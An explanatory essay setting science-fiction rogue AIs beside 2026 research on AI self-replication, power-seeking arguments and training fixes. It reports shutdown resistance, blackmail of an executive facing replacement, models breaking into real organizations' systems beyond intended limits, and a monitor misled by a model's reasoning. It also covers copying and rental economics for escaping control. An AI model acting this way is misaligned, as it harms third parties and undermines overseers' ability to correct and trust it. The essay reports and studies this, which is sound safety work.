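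*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), a Palisade Research study, reports that in test networks the best open-weight model put a working copy of itself on another machine in 33 percent of attempts. The best closed model put a working copy of another model on a new machine in 81 percent. Both figures exclude attempts in which the models refused. The test machines lacked the defenses of a well-run company, so the rates would be lower outside the tests. The results are still far short of the escapes in fiction.

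### Fifty-six minutes then, thirty-three now

Sending a copy of a modern model, at least, takes no longer than sending a copy of P-1 would have, although people often assume that modern models are too big to spread the way P-1 did. One megabyte, or eight million bits, is a reasonable estimate for the size of a copy of P-1, given how much storage it used on each computer. A telephone line of the period carrying 2,400 bits a second would have taken about 56 minutes to send it.

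A model with 122 billion parameters, the size of the largest one that Air and colleagues copied, has 244 gigabytes of weights at two bytes per parameter. A connection of one gigabit per second, which is ordinary for a server, would send them in about 33 minutes. The modern copy is 244,000 times as large as P-1's, but the connection is more than 400,000 times as fast.

The transfer time depends on the connection speed and on how many bytes are used to store each parameter. The copies that Air and colleagues sent were about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter, and would take 16 minutes at the same speed. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, the full 244 gigabytes would take more than a day.

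### Few computers can run the copy

Once the copy arrives, it needs a computer that can run it. P-1 can run on almost any computer in the novel that has a line and some spare storage. A 122-billion-parameter model is much harder to place, because it has to fit into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. Nvidia's H100, a leading GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights would need four H100s at two bytes per parameter, or two in the packed version, and most computers don't have any.

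Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to a real outbreak is probably finding servers with suitable GPUs. Only a small share of the servers on the internet have them, and a spreading program would also have to be able to reach those servers and break into them.

The strongest closed models would be far harder to copy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some may have upwards of 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, those parameters would take up 10 terabytes, which would take 22 hours to send at one gigabit per second and need 125 H100s just to hold. Such a model could run in very few places, all of them data centers whose owners would notice. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins makes the same point about Anthropic's Mythos, and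 adds that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network".

One mind running across many ordinary machines can't be ruled out for smaller models. In October 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the model, but together they had 60. The model ran slowly. If one box failed, part of the model would be missing, unless the program could replace lost pieces as the PARC worm did.

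The same researchers put an AI worm on one of eight simulated devices and had it try to set up a working model on each of the others. Only GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Small models could do the steps individually but couldn't combine them. Anthropic estimated that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

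Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, pointed out that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords, so "the experiment was engineered to succeed". The missing passwords are a fair objection to any claim that an outbreak is close. The instruction to spread matters less, since a criminal could give the same one. I think a bigger gap is that nobody has yet reported a model that both runs on real television boxes and spreads. The model in one experiment ran on the boxes but didn't spread, and the model in the other spread but was running on cloud computers set up to behave like such devices.

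Part of the experiment closely resembles Ryan's novel. When the small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. In the novel, P-1's ancestor, The System, passes on everything it has learned to each new copy.

Other researchers have studied the secret use of other people's hardware more directly. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype virus that runs AI models on the GPUs of the computers it infects.

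### Paying the rent

The largest addition to what the stories imagined is the idea that an AI could rent computers as well as break into them, and METR has focused more on renting. Cloud companies rent GPUs to customers by the hour over the internet, without meeting them in person. In 2024, METR was studying which abilities an AI would need in order to acquire, pay for and maintain its own GPUs on a large scale.

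Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for the single GPU that their smaller models need, and $5 to $8 for the pair that the largest one needs. Running a copy of a smaller model all year would therefore cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000. A copy that earned less than that would run out of money and stop, but one that earned twice its rent could pay for a second copy, and the two could pay for two more. This growth would start as soon as one copy could reliably earn more than a few dollars an hour. It wouldn't continue forever, because the copies would soon be competing for the same freelance jobs or the same victims.

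P-1 also handles money, but it breaks into the banks and takes it. Modern banks and payment companies check their customers' identities, and these checks were the one part of *RepliBench* where no model had any success. The models could navigate cloud companies' websites, handle cryptocurrency and sometimes persuade simulated people to give them money. The UK AI Security Institute expected later models to do much better on the identity checks, because AI image generators had improved since the test.

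A person could also pass the check on the AI's behalf. The human accomplice has survived in AI-risk writing better than most of the machinery in these books. METR counts a system as autonomous even if it hires or manipulates people to help it, so Wintermute would qualify with Armitage's help, and P-1 with Burgess's.

A rogue AI that rents computers has less to hide than P-1, which conceals its presence from owners who don't know that anyone else is using their computers. A cloud company knows it has a customer, so the AI only has to conceal that the customer is a rogue AI. But renting leaves an account and payment records, and the company can cut off the AI's access immediately.

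### Getting every copy back

Kinniment and colleagues write that once an AI can spread copies outside human control, it becomes much harder to limit what it might do, because one has to consider "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". The copies could work on making more copies or better ones. P-1's many copies protect it in the same way.

Shoch and Hupp could stop every worm at PARC with a single packet because they had built the worms to shut down when they received it. The developer of an open-weight model can't stop every copy this way, since anyone running the model can change the software around it. Even shutting down every running copy wouldn't be enough if the weights remained on somebody's disk.

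But a modern copy is easier to spot than P-1. The experts in Live Science's article point out that hundreds of gigabytes moving across a company's network ought to attract attention. A GPU that is busy when nobody has given it work should too. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible but note that companies that use AI move large models around all the time. They cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder.

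Whether ten days is too long depends on how fast the program spreads. Anthropic expects a worm built on small models to double its number of devices every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single infected device would become about ten by the tenth day, few enough for a competent team to clean up. After two months there would be about a million. At its first-day rate, P-1 would have run out of computers by the tenth day, so people would have more time to stop the modern worm if they were looking for it.

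### Is this the danger to worry about first?

METR saw self-copying as one threat among others, and not clearly the worst. In its March 2024 procedure, it described acquiring GPUs as one component of some extreme risks and wrote that AI systems doing AI research on their own might be "of even greater concern", though it didn't argue this at length.

An AI running on rented or stolen computers must devote much of its effort to avoiding detection, and if it grows large enough to spend serious money, it attracts attention from the police and banks. It must also improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with a fraction of their computing power, or become obsolete. Meanwhile, people deliberately run millions of other AI systems, some of them on sensitive work such as designing the next generation of AI. An AI given such work has no need to escape. Mike, the computer in Heinlein's 1966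 novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, likewise got control of the colony's air, water and telephones as part of its job.

The argument is weaker against a superintelligence, which might outwit both the police and the companies. It also assumes that a runaway has to compete with the best models to do harm, which a worm that only steals and extorts would not need to do. Some people add that natural selection would favor the copies best at avoiding deletion. Selection requires variation, though, and copies with identical weights have little, as the Puppet Master complains in *Ghost in the Shell*. They could still differ in their instructions and in the notes they inherit, which made a large difference in Anthropic's experiment.

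According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first made autonomous replication, or self-copying, a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved self-copying to a category for further research, where it no longer holds up a release.

Concern about self-copying models has since partly returned. Anthropic dropped the threshold in 2026 but was warning about such models again by October of that year. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers were especially alarmed that summer by runaway AI programs that got onto the internet and, at least once, coordinated with one another there.

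METR still studies AI that runs without permission, but much of its attention has shifted to the developers' own computers. The central threat in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running inside an AI company without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the assessment. METR concluded that these models could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down, and it expected that to change substantially within months.

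A rogue deployment of this kind wouldn't have to steal its weights, find a computer or pay for computing, because it would already be running on its developer's machines. This makes it more like Colossus than P-1, except that Colossus's makers knew where it was. They would also have known if anyone had refused to let it be inspected, whereas METR's four companies could have withdrawn from the assessment without the public hearing of it, at any point before they approved the use of their information.

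## Which of the stories' motives did AI-risk writers keep?

The machines in these stories have several reasons to escape. AM hates people. HARLIE, P-1 and Skynet don't want to be switched off. Colossus and WOPR take the job their makers gave them too far. Wintermute has a compulsion its designer apparently built in. Brunner's tapeworm has no motive of its own and follows Haflinger's instructions.

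Some of the machines belong in two groups. P-1 starts with orders to find storage and avoid detection, and says its mind grew out of them. Colossus starts by keeping the peace and later expects people to love it.

AI-risk writers replaced most of these motives with one argument. Whatever a machine is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more if it stays switched on, gets plenty of resources and keeps people from changing its goal. It therefore has a reason to do all three, even if it feels nothing.

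### The chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. A speaker on the ethics of military robots had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines, so Omohundro explained why a chess robot could be dangerous too. He predicts in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

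Like Omohundro's robot, the Master Control Program in *Tron* started out playing chess and went on to seize other people's programs. But it wants power for itself, whereas the robot wants power only to play more chess. Omohundro mentions no film or novel, so this is just a resemblance.

Nick Bostrom developed the argument four years later. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, combined it with what he called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. A brilliant machine might want nothing except to calculate the digits of pi, so people can't count on intelligence to bring kindness or good sense with it. The whole argument runs roughly like this:

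1. A machine has a goal and chooses the actions that it predicts will best achieve it.
2. At least part of the goal lies in the future.
3. In most situations, the machine will achieve more of the goal if it is still running, has more resources and still has the same goal.
4. It therefore has a reason to protect itself, gather resources and prevent changes to its goal, almost regardless of what the goal is.
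5. If it is intelligent enough to work this out, and nothing it values more stands in the way, it will act on that reason, against people if necessary.

Suppose a chess robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible. It wins 10 a day and will last another 300 days, but there is a 1 percent chance that its owner is about to switch it off for good. That risk lowers its expected total by 30 games, which is 1 percent of 3,000. If the robot can disable the switch in half a day, it gives up only five games, so it should disable it.

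A machine has a similar reason to protect its goal. Omohundro imagines a book-loving machine that somebody alters to burn books. The altered machine would work against the original's goal, so the original has a reason to prevent the change.

Omohundro's chess robot only has to multiply and compare, which requires neither consciousness nor malice. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's name for these tendencies, "drives", because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

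This makes AM's hatred unnecessary, and AI-risk writers dropped it. Bostrom uses science fiction mainly to warn against assuming that nonhuman minds have human motives. He quotes Yudkowsky on old magazine covers that show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked whether a giant bug would find her attractive. Similarly, AM resents its confinement much as a human prisoner would, which makes the story powerful but is a poor guide to what a machine would want.

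AI-risk writers also dropped the moment of awakening, at least in its original form. Skynet becomes self-aware on a particular day, and Heinlein's Mike "woke up". In Bostrom's account, a machine becomes more likely to recognize these reasons as it becomes more intelligent. He does describe a sudden change, in which a machine might cooperate with people for as long as that serves its goal, then turn on them once it expects to do better without them. A change in its circumstances could be enough to cause this, even if its mind and goal stayed the same.

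### How close Colossus came

D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus* already had most of the tendencies that Omohundro expects of the chess robot. The computer Colossus has a job to do. It threatens two governments to get back a link that makes it more capable, punishes people who tamper with its missiles, and orders people to build a more advanced computer.

The chess robot example is meant to show that even a machine with a harmless job can be dangerous. Jones didn't make that general claim in *Colossus*, so a reader could decide that the Americans' mistake was to connect the computer to missiles, or to word its orders badly, and that a computer with a harmless job would have been safe.

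Bostrom thought that software, which can copy itself or move to other hardware, might care little about preserving any particular version of itself as long as its goal survived. Wintermute fits this theory, since it expects to stop existing when it merges with Neuromancer and works for the merger anyway. P-1 blows up the building it is in, but it has another copy elsewhere. HARLIE has no copy, so he has good reason to fight for the one machine he runs on. In this theory, a machine would resist being switched off because of a calculation rather than fear, and the result would depend on whether it had a backup.

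### Having a reason and acting on it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks the argument proves much less than people suppose. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to show that machines will want power so badly that nothing else they value holds them back. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors.

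In the chess example, suppose the robot also has a rule against touching its switch, and it treats breaking the rule as being as bad as losing 100 games. At a 1 percent risk, it would gain only 25 games by disabling the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. At a 50 percent risk, it stands to lose 1,500 games, so it breaks the rule. The robot always has some reason to resist, but nobody can predict what it will do without knowing how much everything else matters to it.

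Defenders largely accept this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) maintains that shutdown sets back any goal that takes time to achieve, so there is no need to count the possible goals that would lead a machine to resist. It concedes, however, that this gives a machine an incentive to resist but does not predict that it will. The abstract of Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) had already described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Much of the dispute is therefore about how hard the drives are to counteract.

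Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain kind of model, most ways of assigning rewards favor keeping options open. Being switched off leaves a machine with no options, so most of these imaginary machines would avoid it. In reply, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that a machine can move around in but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so by the same theorem most machines would go in. A clever machine would presumably realize that Dreamland is little better than being off, but in that case the number of available states is a poor guide to what a machine will do.

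Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even machines with randomly chosen desires would lean toward certain choices, including ones that preserve their desires and leave less to chance, but does not include a general tendency to seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that machines tend to seek power, for machines that always choose whatever has the best expected result. Such a machine, if its goals are unknown, is more likely to choose a position that clearly gives it more power over what happens than the alternative does.

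Often, though, neither position is clearly more powerful. A machine that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants protection against the few terrible ones, while a machine that dislikes nearly everything wants a better chance of the few outcomes it likes, so the two would disagree about which position is stronger. But nearly absolute power would tempt almost any machine, because it could then bring about whatever it wanted. Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts most when a machine has a good chance of such power, and may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky. The argument therefore fits Colossus, which holds a nuclear arsenal, better than HARLIE, who has to deal with a board of directors. Tarsney also notes that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent machine would be more than enough to worry about.

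Even the claim about protecting goals has critics. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that a rational machine has no need to preserve its goal, because once it has given the goal up, it can't be failing to pursue it. That may be right about what counts as irrational, but it is less reassuring as a prediction. A machine that chooses actions by how many books they will save can still foresee that it will save none if its goal changes to burning them.

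### Does the machine plan ahead?

The argument also depends on the machine having a goal that extends beyond the next few minutes. A chess robot whose goal covered only today's 10 games would lose a tenth of a game, on average, to a 1 percent risk of being switched off, so it wouldn't give up five games to prevent that.

Present AI models may not pursue goals consistently enough for the argument to apply. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks repeatedly and measured how much of their error varied between attempts. A model that goes wrong differently each time isn't pursuing any particular goal, though one that keeps making the same mistake might be pursuing the wrong one. They expect future AI systems to cause occasional "industrial accidents" but to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Larger models were more consistent in some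 experiments but not in others, so the researchers doubt that size alone will eliminate the erratic behavior.

Experiments on shutdown give the argument some support, but only on a small scale. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to continue between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, eliminated the resistance in the three models it tested.

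Thorstad finds it unsurprising that models told to finish a task tried to finish it. But the argument predicts this behavior, since a model can't solve the next problem once it is off. The results don't suggest that the models valued their own existence. Most of them obeyed a clear instruction, whereas P-1 ignores Burgess's order to delete itself.

### What moved the models in 2026?

By the summer of 2026 there was evidence from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models got into real organizations' systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. They worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time.

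In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, 15 outside computers installed it, and the model got into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into another organization's system and stopped when it recognized a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after trying and failing to abandon its task.

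In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on what a model claimed to believe. It now found two faults in the models themselves. They recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm, and they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real.

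Anthropic tested this by showing each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of the evidence came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so in only about 1 percent of its steps. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might be real but was about as likely to go ahead. Telling the model outright that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

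Nothing in these four cases looks like AM. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation with other AI agents and no attempt to hide evidence. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it has given METR access for an independent investigation. Later questioning complicates the picture slightly, because Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when told that its operators wouldn't read them, and in 13 percent otherwise.

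The September findings don't cover a fifth case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

The models in the four cases didn't behave much like P-1 or Skynet either. When researchers replayed the research model's run and offered it a way to end the task without a penalty, it always took the offer if its original target had just disappeared. A machine desperate to continue would be unlikely to do that. But ending a task isn't permanent shutdown, so this doesn't show how the model would react to a real threat. Mythos 5 did try to get money for something its plan required, which is the kind of resource-gathering Omohundro described, though on a very small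 scale.

Literal obedience explains more, because the instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, and a model pursuing only the hidden data could treat any system it could reach as permitted. Opus 4.7 did roughly that. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse, because it wrote that attacking the real software library would not be okay, then concluded that the library was probably simulated. Thorstad takes comfort from a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster, but Mythos 5 had also given the right answer and went ahead anyway.

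Among the fictional machines, WOPR is the closest match to Mythos 5. WOPR asks what the difference is between a game and a real war, and Mythos 5 wrote several times that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, though it did not write this when it was considering something harmful. Both pursue a task that somebody set as an exercise, through connections that people should not have left open.

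These cases also resemble Wintermute, because the models seemed unable to abandon a plan. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic found no single cause, but it had trained two versions of the model and released the one without certain exercises that rewarded giving up on an impossible task. It now considers that choice a mistake. AI-risk writers have therefore kept the built-in drive, but as an accident of training rather than a designer's plan.

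The cases only partly fit Hägele and colleagues' idea of an industrial accident. Nobody has found a long-range plan behind them, but they weren't random. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. A model can evidently be quite consistently reckless without having any goal of its own.

Brunner's worm, which carries out a person's plan, has a counterpart in AI-risk writers' warnings about people who would use AI to do harm. These writers changed the role of the human accomplice more. Auberson loves HARLIE, and Burgess risks prison for P-1, but in the instrumental argument people are only useful or in the way, and a machine would keep a bargain only while doing so served its goals. Wintermute's successor pays everyone after it no longer needs them, though under that argument it would have no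 obvious reason to.

In the four 2026 cases, no person knowingly helped. But when Anthropic later ran one of its AI-based monitoring systems over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the system flagged about half. Mythos 5 apparently won over its monitor without trying, whereas HARLIE had to work hard to win over the people who were supposed to judge him.

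## Have these stories changed the debate about AI, or AI models themselves?

Anthropic traced part of the trouble in the 2026 break-ins to its own training choices. It has suggested that an earlier problem, models that blackmailed people to avoid replacement, came from text that portrays AI as evil, including science fiction. People had been arguing for much longer about how the same stories affect human audiences.

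### "It's only science fiction"

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, published an essay called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those instincts, and that AI, which didn't evolve, won't have them unless somebody builds them in. This is a good answer to Ellison's AM but not to Omohundro's chess robot, which would resist being switched off even without such instincts.

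Other critics treat the whole subject as a delusion. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes one who writes of "all this SuperAI nonsense" and brings up Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. The critic admits that some people who fear AI don't believe in the Basilisk, so refuting it doesn't address their reasons.

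The New Atlantis discusses a writer named Saenz, who isn't worried about a "robot apocalypse" and thinks *The Terminator*, *Battlestar Galactica*, *2001* and *The Matrix* all got it wrong. Yet he seems to doubt that human intelligence could restrain an AI that rewrites its own program.

People who do worry about AI complain about *The Terminator* too. In *followup on terminator*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one contributor says "AI risk is not like *Terminator*" is meant to convey that the danger comes from intelligence, not robot soldiers, and that there would be no robot war because people would lose at once. The contributor also thinks the average person confuses AI with robotics.

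The film's defenders reply that Skynet acts in self-defense, much as AI-risk writers would predict. Both sides are partly right, but the survivors win their long war, so a viewer could easily conclude that people would have time to organize.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

People brought up science fiction so often when Yudkowsky discussed advanced AI that he wrote an essay about it in October 2007, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. More than half the time, he wrote, they responded to the subject by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He had already named the fallacy in a 2003 talk, as Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 note in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*.

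These people treated the films as history, though few thought they were prophecies. If somebody said "suppose we build a very smart AI", they would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet and people here could learn from it.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why stories make poor forecasts. Writers have to entertain, and he quoted Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this may be more likely than a heroic victory over robots. Writers also have to choose one version of events, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30 percent chance and another 20 percent.

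He also objected to picking a film and asking whether it will come true. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ways for the future to go. Each bit of evidence halves the number that remain, so it takes 98 bits to get down to four and only two more to settle on one. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is arguing about the last two bits without having gathered the first 98.

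Yudkowsky caught himself making a similar mistake. Someone had cited a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was making excuses for a fictional character.

His reasoning also applies to people who use films to dismiss a danger. By that reasoning, Skynet is not evidence for or against the possibility that a military AI will turn on people. Fictional dangers can also become real, as when the Internet Worm spread eighteen years after Benford wrote about a self-spreading program in 1970.

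Calling a forecast science fiction is a somewhat reasonable objection if the forecaster got it from a story and has no other reason to believe it. That isn't true of Good's argument about machines that design better machines, or of Omohundro's argument. But a forecast with a villain, a battle and a narrow escape deserves more suspicion than a dull one, because people would enjoy repeating it whether or not it was likely.

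### What do audiences take from the stories?

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The report found that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend toward extremes of hope or fear and often give AI a humanlike body. It warned that these portrayals could distort public debate, but it mostly described the stories and didn't measure their effect on audiences.

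Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed the British public and published the results the following year. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The survey presented eight common ideas about AI's future, four hopeful and four gloomy, and only two made people more excited than concerned. This fits the Royal Society's worry, although people could also be anxious about AI because of their jobs or the news.

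In a 2018 survey experiment on "killer robots", Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have changed their minds, but people with strong feelings about armed machines may also be more likely to watch such films. The best-documented case involving a single viewer is still Reagan's question after *WarGames*.

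### The affair at Summit Bridge

In 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen AI models from several companies in situations much like HARLIE's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known situation. A model monitors the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and can send messages. It learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about as often. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

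Blackmail is a common tactic of fictional computers such as HARLIE and the Master Control Program. But researchers who tested AI models for blackmail gave them a goal, a threat to that goal and a secret to exploit, so the measured blackmail rates apply to one contrived situation and don't show how often models blackmail people in ordinary use.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no such case outside a test, in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. A somewhat similar case has happened since. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a public software library. The agent was trying to coerce him into changing his mind, though nobody was about to switch it off.

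### Anthropic's explanation

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Its developer then trains it to behave as a helpful assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behavior might have accidentally rewarded it, the training in other skills might have done so, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

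Kutasov and colleagues now think the model's behavior in the test was largely due to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the test let the model use tools and act on its own. They suggest that in this unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way AIs tend to act in the text it was trained on. They write that it "most likely" learned this behavior from science fiction.

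The company put this more broadly in a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, saying it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text could include news articles, forum arguments and safety research as well as novels.

The press made the claim sound more certain. The Next Web's headline said Claude learned to blackmail from stories, and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) blamed science fiction. The Next Web also listed Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL 9000 among the causes, neither of which *Teaching Claude Why* mentions. In October 2026 Silicon Canals corrected an article that had called internet science fiction a proven cause.

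Kutasov and colleagues favor the hypothesis that the blackmail has its origin in fiction, but they didn't remove science fiction from a model's training data to see whether the blackmail stopped. Their most direct evidence comes from a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude.

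This result fits an idea called the persona selection model. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes it, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. A different name might bring out a different character. The result suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the name Claude, but it isn't evidence that the other characters came from science fiction.

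### Better stories, and better reasons

If the text a model was trained on caused the trouble, training on different text might help. Kutasov and colleagues generated stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of these stories reduced misbehavior significantly. Training on a much larger collection of such stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

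About 12,000 more stories showed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and managed self-criticism. Adding these to the earlier material cut misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

The lowest rates of misbehavior came from training without stories. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation only reduced misbehavior from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent. These figures are averages over three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, so they aren't directly comparable with the 65 and 19 percent.

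A set one twenty-eighth that size did equally well. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The set worked best when a second pass rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

Stories and advice that explain good behavior could reduce bad behavior whatever its cause, so their success doesn't show what the cause was. The blackmailing models' words suggest another explanation. One model, whose goal was to serve American interests, wrote that its decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". That is nearly Omohundro's argument, and a model could work it out from the prompt without having read about Skynet.

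The models' training text also described many human blackmailers. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with no AI characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in about 1 percent of the conversations with insults.

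The model picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful ones, than from dismissive ones. Nobody has tested whether this holds for longer fiction. If it does, HARLIE, who is charming and useful but turns to blackmail under threat, would be a worse influence than AM. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) blames a more general cause, the dramatic structure that novels share with journalism, blogs and forum posts.

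Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. Silicon Canals points to two qualifications in a footnote: Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in under 1 percent of runs, and later models may have read about the test in pretraining. A model that recognizes Kyle Johnson may behave well for that reason alone. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge the progress on blackmail, but when they looked for other failures, they found models from several companies secretly changing code and helping to hide fraud.

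### Changing what a model reads

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the hypothesis. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text each, varying how the text portrayed AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile nonhuman minds such as HAL, about 9 percent of the total. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents, including research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film plots. AIs misbehaved in the documents given to one of these models and behaved well in those given to the other.

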